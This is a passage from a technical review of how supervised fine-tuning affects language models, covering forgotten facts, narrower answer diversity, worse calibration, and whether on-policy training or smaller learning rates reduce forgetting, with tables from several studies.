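| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better with completion prompts than in a chat, so the chat format does not explain its loss. Its right answers had also become rarer across all the samples. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". (The caption to their results says the last two columns compare the base model with the tuned model in a chat, while the text links them to the completion prompt.)

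The loss is large, but the test can't show that the facts are gone. If the tuned model still gives a particular right answer 5% of the time, ten samples will all miss it 60% of the time. The 5% margin also allows some lucky guesses, which would help a base model more if its answers were more varied. As Jang and colleagues showed, one wording can fail completely while another succeeds. Khalil and Mourad reduced this problem by reporting each model's best wording, but they picked it using the same 100 questions, so all the scores are a little too high.

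They then tested the four pairs of models on a wider task with six kinds of fact, including the borders of countries and the cities where people died. This time the prompts contained worked examples, and the researchers drew at least 64 answers for each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tuned versions of both Gemma 3 models scored 0.085 lower than their base models. Mistral Nemo lost 0.016 and Gemma 2 27B lost nothing. Because the Gemma 3 losses remained with worked examples and more samples, it is less likely that the tuned models were simply misinterpreting the prompt. But the score depends on the answers a model gives most often, so a model could still retain a fact and produce it too rarely to count.

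The variation between models is also evidence against a fixed loss from instruction tuning. Gemma 2 27B is the same size as the larger Gemma 3 model but lost only 0.08 on the first test, or eight questions out of 100, and some of that could be chance. The difference is probably due to how the Gemma 3 models were trained, but not necessarily to supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues surveyed open models and found that most released tuned versions had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback or preference optimization. Those later stages may cause further losses or, as Thede and colleagues found with preference optimization, partly reverse earlier ones.

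### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would follow individual facts through a training run that used only supervised fine-tuning. Researchers would start with a base model whose pretraining contained no instruction data and choose facts that it answered reliably in several wordings. They would save a copy of the model after each pass through the instruction data. For every fact that a copy failed, they would try prompts suited to that copy, add worked examples and draw several hundred samples under the same settings as for the base model. They could also calculate the probability of the right answer directly and compare it with those of similar wrong answers, which would remove most of the uncertainty from sampling.

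For facts the model still got wrong, researchers would use the method of Zheng and colleagues, retraining the model on some of the lost facts and testing it on the others. They should also retrain the base model in the same way, to see whether the retraining itself changes the scores.

Finally, researchers would reteach the model the remaining lost facts, alongside equally obscure facts that the base model had never known. If the lost facts needed far fewer examples, some trace had survived. If they needed just as many, the model had for practical purposes lost them. Researchers could then report how much training it took to restore each ability, which would be more useful than just labeling it hidden or erased.

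## Whether a narrower range of answers is a loss or the purpose

After instruction tuning, a model can still be capable of giving a right answer but give it so rarely that it doesn't appear in twenty samples. Tuning makes this more likely because it concentrates probability on fewer answers. Researchers disagree about whether this narrowing is a loss or the purpose of tuning.

### How one example lowers every alternative

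Each SFT step favors the example answer over every other answer, good or bad. Suppose someone asks for a name for a black cat, and the base model divides its probability among three suitable names and one continuation that is another request. The training example's answer is Shadow, which the base model gives a probability of 0.30. For simplicity, assume that each answer is a single token and that one large training step, with a step size of 2, changes the scores directly. The step raises Shadow's score by 2 × (1 − 0.30) = 1.4 and lowers each other score by twice that answer's probability.

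| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow (the example) | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Midnight | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pepper | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| A request for a dog's name | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Midnight falls to a third of its original probability, while the useless continuation falls to 45% of its original probability. The training loss most strongly reduces the probability of the alternatives that the base model considered most likely.

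The training loss can favor more than one answer. If the training data repeated the request, with Shadow as the answer half the time and Midnight the other half, the model would minimize the loss by giving each a probability of 0.5. But instruction datasets usually have one answer per request, and developers often train on them several times.

### Better answers of fewer kinds

People who think instruction tuning selects a format consider the narrower range of answers intentional. Someone who asks a model to name a cat has no use for a reply that is itself a request about a dog, and usually needs only one good name.

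Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide evidence for both sides. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On story-writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final tuned models. Yet a language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. One tuned model's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike.

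A narrower range of answers is an improvement for a reader who wants one story, but a loss for a writer looking for ten different ideas. The loss may matter more on contested topics, where one version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues warn that such a model may present a single perspective on questions where people legitimately disagree, although their measure cannot show which views have disappeared.

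The training data seems to affect when the narrowing happens. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned one version on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. This removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks, and later stages changed little. They made a second version by fine-tuning that model again on answers from more sources. After this step, its variety was only 38% below the base model's, but preference optimization then removed another 23 points. The first version ended with 38% of the base model's variety and the second with 34%. Because the second started from the first, the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of using more sources.

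### Rare patterns and forgotten knowledge

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose two causes for the narrowing. A model may ignore rare patterns in the tuning data, or it may forget some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters for one pass over Alpaca. Each model then wrote ten endings for each of 100 short stories and ten answers to each of 129 short questions.

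They could not observe the two causes directly, so they compared standard SFT with losses designed to counter them:

- Focal loss gives more weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, which should help it learn rare patterns. With the setting used here, a token with a probability of 0.9 has about 0.4% of its usual effect on the weights, while one with a probability of 0.1 has about 29% more than usual.
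- GEM is meant to reduce forgetting. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it amounts to applying the standard loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. The example token gets close to 1 sooner in that copy, so training stops pushing earlier.
- TOFU, their own loss, combines the two.

The table shows the results for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter base model. Overlap measures how much wording the ten answers share, from 0 to 100, and a language model graded quality from 0 to 5.

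| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, questions | Quality, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Standard SFT doubled the overlap on stories and more than tripled it on questions. TOFU kept much of the improvement in quality with far less narrowing, so much of the narrowing was unnecessary for better answers. The other models showed a similar pattern, except that Qwen3-8B's stories became slightly more varied after standard SFT, which the researchers attribute to the model's earlier post-training.

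Variety alone is not enough, however. Training Mistral with another loss function in the comparison cut its overlap on stories to 3.7, but quality fell to 2.5, well below the base model's.

The evidence that variety is lost through ignoring rare patterns and through forgetting is indirect. Focal loss and GEM both reduce how strongly training raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, so either could limit the narrowing whatever its cause. The results support the idea that standard SFT raises these probabilities too strongly, but they don't show how much of the lost variety comes from each cause.

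The researchers also tested whether more variety helps with mathematics. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model solved 81.7% of problems at least once in 16 attempts after standard SFT and 88.0% after TOFU, although the share of correct attempts fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. But they sampled the standard model at temperature 1.0 and the TOFU model at 0.3, so the difference may not come from the training alone. They also give no figures for the untuned model, so the results don't show what standard SFT took away.

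### Keeping plausible alternatives alive

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, tried to protect the alternatives that the base model considered plausible. At each position in an example answer, their method takes the base model's ten most likely tokens and removes the example token if it is among them. It then adds a term to the loss:

−log p(y) + μ × KL(q̂ ‖ p̂)

Here p(y) is the probability of the example token, and q̂ and p̂ are the base and tuned models' probabilities for the remaining alternatives, with each set rescaled to sum to 1. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets are. The researchers set μ to 1.

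The extra term preserves the proportions among the alternatives but not their total probability. In the cat example, the probability of Shadow could still rise to 0.74. The alternatives would share the remaining 0.26 in their original proportions, leaving Midnight with 0.11 and the useless continuation with 0.06.

The researchers checked whether alternatives disappeared in practice by looking at tokens that the base model had given a probability of at least 5%. After standard SFT on general instruction data, between 3.7% and 13.3% of these tokens had fallen below 0.1%, depending on the model. With LP-SFT, the range was 0.8% to 1.8%. Most alternatives therefore survived even standard SFT, but a long solution has many positions where a useful one could disappear.

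The next table shows scores after training on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 61,000 examples. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 30,000 examples with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

| Test | 14B base | 14B SFT | 14B LP-SFT | 72B base | 72B SFT | 72B LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
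| Math, one attempt | 69.5 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 55.9 |
| Math, 16 attempts | 89.4 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 88.4 |
| Programming, one attempt | 69.6 | 60.3 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 48.1 | 66.1 |
| Programming, ten attempts | 87.9 | 80.6 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| Average of all nine scores | 66.8 | 57.3 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 54.0 | 63.8 |

Standard SFT clearly did harm here, since scores fell both for single attempts and for several attempts. If it had only removed wrong answers, the single-attempt scores would have risen and the scores for several attempts would have held steady. LP-SFT recovered most of the average loss at 14 billion parameters and all of it at 72 billion. At the larger size, training took almost the same computing time as standard SFT, and the one-time preparation of the base model's probabilities added about a fifth.

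LP-SFT did not help every model. Llama-3.1-8B solved more math problems after standard SFT than after LP-SFT, both with one attempt (10.8% against 9.4%) and with 16 (45.8% against 42.0%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the alternatives in stronger base models are more worth preserving.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, among answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

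calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. Zero is perfect, and 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, measured this for supervised fine-tuning alone. They tested three base models before and after fine-tuning, using four-option questions in 42 languages. The table gives their results with the Tülu 3 instruction data.

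| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, SFT | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, SFT | Calibration error, SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 35.9% | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 39.1% | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 44.0% | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

All three models became more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Label smoothing lowers the target for the token in the training example from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. It removed much of the added calibration error, and all of it for Gemma, with almost no change in accuracy, so the models did not need the extra confidence to answer as well. Tuning's effect on calibration also depends on the test. On harder questions with up to ten options, Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.129 after the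 same tuning.

Measurements on released models reflect later training stages as well as instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. Calibration error was 0.131 higher on average in the post-trained versions when both received the same plain prompt, and it rose by another 0.027 when the post-trained versions received the question in a chat format.

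Preference optimization may cause much of this increase. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Mistral 7B by sampling 50 answers per question and taking the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better. They attribute the difference to SFT using the same kind of loss as pretraining, which penalizes misplaced confidence. A model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time can lower its loss by becoming less confident.

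That argument applies to questions like those in the training data. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), an already tuned Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.034 after SFT on the same kinds of task as the test, compared with 0.135 after reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions, where the training loss does not protect calibration in this way.

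Developers may overlook the problem because most benchmarks give credit only for right answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that "I don't know" and a wrong answer usually both score zero, so guessing doesn't lower a model's score.

### Telling harmful narrowing from harmless

A narrower range of answers can be a harmful loss even when average accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 30% of its attempts, while the tuned model always solves the first and never the second. Tuning raises average accuracy on a single attempt from 30% to 50%. But with 16 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the tuned model still solves only the first.

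Researchers should compare repeated samples from the model before and after tuning, problem by problem. The narrowing is harmless if only wrong and redundant answers have disappeared, but harmful if some problems no longer get any right answer, even if a better prompt could still bring one out.

Olmo 3 shows both patterns. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the reasoning version in 93%, but each solved nearly all the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so tuning had mostly made the model more reliable. On a programming test, the reasoning version was right in more of its attempts than the other tuned version (87.7% against 81.2%) but solved fewer of the problems at least once in 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

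Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among only the correct answers. On one programming test, ignoring wrong answers shrank the loss of variety to less than 10% of its original size, so tuning had mainly removed errors. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Some of this remaining loss may still be harmless, since two correct solutions can differ only in wording. The loss matters more when the solutions use different methods, because a method that is unnecessary for an easy problem may be the only one that works on a harder one.

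Requests for stories and questions of opinion have no single right answer, so judges could discard the answers that nobody would want and then count how many different ones remain.

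## Whether the losses come from the source of the answers or the size of the update

Some researchers think SFT causes forgetting because it makes a model copy answers it would not have written. Others think the source of the answers matters much less, and that models forget because the training steps have been too large.

### Copying one answer and rewarding any right answer

In off-policy training, a model learns from answers that someone or something else wrote, while in on-policy training it learns from answers it writes itself during training. The usual on-policy method is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the model's good answers.

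Researchers measure how far training has moved a model's outputs with the KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two sets are identical.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, two of them correct. One copy of the model learns to imitate answer A, while another gets a reward for any correct answer.

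| Answer | Before training | After copying A | After rewarding any correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| B (correct) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Both copies now always answer correctly. The first puts all its probability on an answer that had a probability of 0.1, which gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. The second only dropped the wrong answer and kept A and B in their old proportions, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.9, or 0.11. Copying a demonstration does not always cause a large divergence. If the demonstration had been B, the first copy's divergence would have been −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

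The divergence depends on which model is P. The table uses the trained model, but studies of forgetting mostly use the starting model. With the starting model as P, both divergences would be infinite, because training has removed an answer completely. If training leaves 1% on each unwanted answer, they are 3.51 and 0.14, so the comparison has the same result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same distinction to compare the training methods themselves, since SFT samples its answers from the target and reinforcement learning samples them from the model.

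### Evidence that on-policy training forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, and tested them all on six general benchmarks. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new skill and the general benchmarks. Both methods improved the new skill by similar amounts, but reinforcement learning left the general scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them considerably, most of all after training on mathematics.

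To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a simple network to recognize pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could be right in many ways. Across roughly 500 versions per method, forgetting on the clothing task followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence on the digits, with an R² of 0.96. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71.

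The most informative versions separated the source of the answers from the distance the network moved. For each digit, the researchers calculated which mix of right labels lay closest to what the network already produced, and used those labels for ordinary SFT. A network trained this way forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model that had been through reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. In both cases the network copied fixed answers, so the distance mattered rather than the source of the answers, and on-policy training was one way to keep that distance short.

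Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a reason why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. If a model samples its own answers and discards the wrong ones, the distribution of the remaining answers diverges less from the model than any other distribution that is always right. Each step of reinforcement learning pulls the model towards such a distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, the process ends at the solution closest to the original model. But the proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models to which neural networks generally don't belong, so it explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close but doesn't guarantee that it will.

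*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap with other models and tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers, which were again filtered for correctness. The table shows the change in points on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, where a negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning, gain | Reinforcement learning, loss elsewhere |
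|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, precise instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

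Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning method also forgot little, though they learned less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from training the model on its own answers.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The model still forgot heavily when they ran SFT on correct answers it had written itself before training. After training on exam questions, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks with its own answers and 28.9 with the larger model's. The argument in *RL's Razor* implies that a model's own correct answers should be the closest possible target. But the researchers sampled only five answers per question, and SFT pushes the probability of each towards 1, so the model can still move a long way. Its KL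 divergence was 39.3 after this SFT, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning.

Forgetting mostly disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which is much more efficient than generating new answers at every step. So "answers the model would have written" has to refer to the current model, not the model before training.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting than Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had, with a correlation of 0.52 across the models for which they report both. On exam questions, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model moved three times as far when trained on the larger model's answers as when trained on its own (9.2 against 3.0), but it lost slightly less (11.9 points against 14.0).

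They use a simulation to explain why SFT should forget more than reinforcement learning. In textbook accounts, training on samples from the target spreads probability widely, which should protect old knowledge. This happened when the simulated model was a single bell curve that started on the old knowledge. After learning the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under SFT's objective and 0.70 under reinforcement learning's. A language model can already do many things, so they also tried a model with two humps, one for old knowledge and one that could move to the new task. SFT's objective then took probability from the old hump, which lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reinforcement learning's objective moved the other hump and left the old one largely unchanged. When they put the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to forget too.

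### On-policy training from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers, and a developer with a set of good examples may not have one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs only the examples. The same model is used as both a student, which is given the question, and a teacher, which is also given the example answer.

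1. The student reads the question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher reads the question and the example answer, with a request to respond in its own words and include its thinking.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, based on what the student has written so far.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
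5. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, as a running average.

The student learns how the teacher, which is the same model shown the example, would continue the student's own text, rather than copying the example. On a tool-use task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model chose the right tool call 42% of the time without the example and 100% of the time with it. The perfect score is less impressive because the example contains the answer, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

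On chemistry, tool use and medical questions, SDFT learned the new skill better than SFT and caused no significant loss on six general benchmarks. On the tool-use task, copying a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked better than standard SFT but worse than SDFT, so the good teacher explains only part of the gain. SDFT also avoided the damage that SFT did to a reasoning model. When the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B was trained on medical answers that contained no reasoning, SFT cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

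Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT needs 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes about four times as long. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though it has not been given a text. A 3-billion-parameter model learned less from SDFT than from SFT because it was not good enough at using the example. The researchers also had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that does not write out its reasoning into one that does.

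The researchers tried a range of settings for SFT and the other methods they compared, and kept the version with the best score on the new task without considering how much each version had forgotten.

### How correct examples can still cause errors

The SFT answers in most of these experiments were correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, in a simple model, copying correct answers can cause errors on something else. The paper's example of style is that "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always use the same one. SFT teaches the model this preference along with the answer. Reinforcement learning does not, if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

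A preference about wording can change the meaning of an answer. Suppose a model gives whichever answer scores highest, and the right answer to an old question is "no". The model then trains on a new task where the teacher always writes "yes" rather than "yeah", but uses "no" and "nope" equally often.

| Answer | Score before | Change from the teacher's style | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
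| nope | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| yes | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| yeah | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The average score for each meaning has not changed, so the negative answers still score higher on average. But "yes" now has the highest single score, so the model gives the wrong answer. The habit affects the old question because the model links the habit to features of the new task's prompts, and the old question shares some of them.

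The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model is a single layer that turns a fixed list of features into scores, and each answer is one token.
- One rule decides the right answer in both the old and the new task.
- The model starts with no errors on the old task and no preference about wording.
- The new task's prompts lean in some direction, so that their average is not zero.
- The teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other.
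- Each step uses the average over all possible prompts, which removes the effects of a small sample.

Under these conditions, SFT produces errors on the old task for part of training, while reinforcement learning produces none. If training continues with small enough steps, the SFT errors shrink towards zero. In simulations with eight tasks in sequence, SFT caused some forgetting at every learning rate the researchers tried, but its disadvantage under these averaged steps disappeared when the teachers had no preferences about wording or when the prompts did not lean in any direction.

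Liang and colleagues prove that correct examples are not enough to prevent forgetting. Their proof can't show how much of the forgetting in a large language model comes from style, because they studied neither deep networks nor answers longer than one token. It also complicates the view that instruction tuning mainly sets the form of answers, since in their setting learning the form damages the substance.

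### The case that the steps were too large

The competing explanation is that the losses come from the size of the update, regardless of who wrote the answers. A large training step can improve the new task slightly more than a small one while doing much more damage to other abilities. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the general losses from training on a specialized field, with comparable results in that field. It also reports that neither smaller learning rates nor any other remedy tested removed the losses in every case.

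Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, applied this idea by repeating several of the experiments behind the on-policy explanation. They changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step. The next table shows their results for the tool-use task from the SDFT paper, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

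| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| SFT, large steps | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT, small steps | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |

With the smaller steps, SFT scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of its general ability. (The rounded averages in the table differ by 9.28.) A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have chosen the large steps and lost about nine points of general ability to gain one in tool use. Much of the loss was in following precise instructions, where the score fell from 73.26 to 40.05 with large steps but only to 69.86 with small ones.

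The researchers then returned to the Llama models from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell in the next table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average loss on the other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, large steps | SFT, small steps | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, exam questions | 9.34 / 33.00 | 12.13 / −0.55 | 11.95 / 1.22 |
| 8B, precise instructions | 22.56 / 25.92 | 18.16 / 1.60 | 21.39 / 1.97 |
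| 1B, exam questions | 4.32 / 24.00 | 6.23 / 2.72 | 8.65 / 0.09 |
| 1B, precise instructions | 26.25 / 20.77 | 24.61 / 3.88 | 21.60 / 0.26 |

In the first row, a loss of 33 points disappears, and SFT even learns the new task better. Most of the gap between the two methods in these experiments therefore came from the settings. Reinforcement learning still forgot less in both experiments with the small model, and in one of them it also learned more.

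Chen and colleagues had tried a smaller learning rate themselves, using the models' own initial answers. It reduced forgetting but could not match the larger rate on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. The batch size may explain part of the disagreement, because a small learning rate can only teach a new task if training takes enough steps. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 for exam questions, which gives about 190 steps in two passes through 12,000 examples. Joshi, Srebro and Malach used batches of 16, which gives 1,500.

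The size of single steps seems to matter more than the total change in the weights. In the first row of the table, the run with small steps had a fifth of the other run's learning rate but eight times as many steps. Summed over all steps, its learning rate was therefore 1.6 times the other run's total, yet it forgot nothing. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs during training by tracking how far the weights had moved, using three measures. They found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't.

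### SFT and SDFT when both are well tuned

Even if SFT can do well with the right settings, a developer might not find them. Joshi and colleagues therefore chose settings by a fixed rule. For each version, they added the gain on the new task to the change in the average of nine general abilities, then picked the version with the highest total. For most tests, they chose the version using one set of questions and reported results on another, but the tool-use test was too small to divide.

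| New task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | SDFT, gain | SDFT, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods' totals differ by less than a point on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is ahead by about 8 points on questions from the American bar exam. If a developer accepts a loss of up to 3 points elsewhere, SDFT can gain 18.5 points on the bar exam, compared with 7.3 for SFT. Many of the bar exam test questions were rewordings of training questions, so this task depended more than the others on memorizing new material, but the researchers do not establish that this is why SFT did worse.

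They also grant that SDFT is less sensitive to its settings. It tolerated a wider range of learning rates before mild losses became catastrophic, and when the learning rate was too high, it usually lost less than SFT. But its settings still mattered. On the bar exam, choosing them only by the score on the new task gained 0.1 points on that task and lost another 3.1 elsewhere. Choosing SFT's settings the same way on chemistry gained 2.2 points and lost 7.1.

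At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model had to write an answer, such as code or mathematics, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests where it chose among given answers. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge that seems lost to catastrophic forgetting, but no longer express it properly.

### How far the two explanations agree

The two explanations are closer than their supporters suggest, because both concern how far training moves a model. Answers the model would rarely give set a distant target, and a large step moves the model a long way towards any target. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal linked the two in their experiments with digits, where the individual steps that changed the network's outputs most also tended to point in the direction that increased the loss on clothing.

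A model doesn't have to learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach trained models on other models' answers with very little forgetting, and *RL's Razor* itself reports a version of SFT that forgot less than reinforcement learning. On-policy training does seem to help, by making it easier to stay close to the starting model, which gives a developer more room for error.

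The learning rate does not explain everything either. *RL's Razor* tested SFT with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and reinforcement learning still had the better trade-off. It also tested SFT on chemistry with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where high accuracy always came with substantial losses. Joshi and colleagues trained models of the same sizes on the same collection of chemistry questions but saw losses of less than 2 points. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in the SDFT paper and could not say why. Thede and colleagues found that preference optimization did much less damage than instruction tuning at the same learning rate, so the learning rate can't explain that difference.

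It is also unclear how to measure the change that matters for forgetting. The change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly in both *RL's Razor* and the experiments of Joshi, Srebro and Malach. KL divergence on the new task predicted it very well in a small network, fairly well in one set of language models and only moderately in another. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

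### From narrow skills to general instruction tuning

All of the language models in these experiments had already been through post-training, and the researchers then taught them one narrow skill, or a few in turn. The experiments did not test the step that first turns a base model into an assistant, so the results may not apply to it.

A model that already follows instructions can often solve some of the new problems, so reinforcement learning has right answers to reward. A base model may answer a plain request properly only rarely. In the earlier example, raising the base model's share of direct answers from 3% to 95% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.1, whatever the training method and whoever writes the answers. This is more than the 2.30 for copying answer A. On-policy training might protect a model less in this situation. The simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests this, because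 reinforcement learning began to forget as the new task moved further away. The difficulty of using SDFT to make a model start reasoning in writing also suggests it.

On the other hand, a large KL divergence may do less harm when most of it comes from a change of format. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a model's responses to plain requests can change a lot while the model keeps nearly everything it knew. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting would then be quite different for general instruction tuning than for chemistry questions.

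To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to compare models that have moved equally far from the same base model. They would choose a base model whose pretraining contained no instruction data, and use one broad set of requests throughout. Some versions would learn from answers by people or a stronger model. Others would learn from answers that the current model writes using a few worked examples. The researchers would collect new answers from it at regular intervals and filter them to keep quality similar. For each source, they would vary the learning rate, batch size and number of steps widely. They would then measure every version's KL divergence from the base model on the same requests, its ability to follow new instructions, and its earlier abilities, each with a suitable prompt.

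They could then compare versions that follow instructions equally well and diverge equally from the base model. If the versions trained on answers written by others have lost more, the source of the answers causes some of the loss. If the losses are equal, only the divergence matters, and developers can choose whichever method reaches a given quality with the least divergence. The experiment would also show whether SFT with small steps can stay as close to the base model as on-policy training can, or whether learning good behavior from others' answers always moves the model further away.

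## Whether abilities can be kept without giving up the gains

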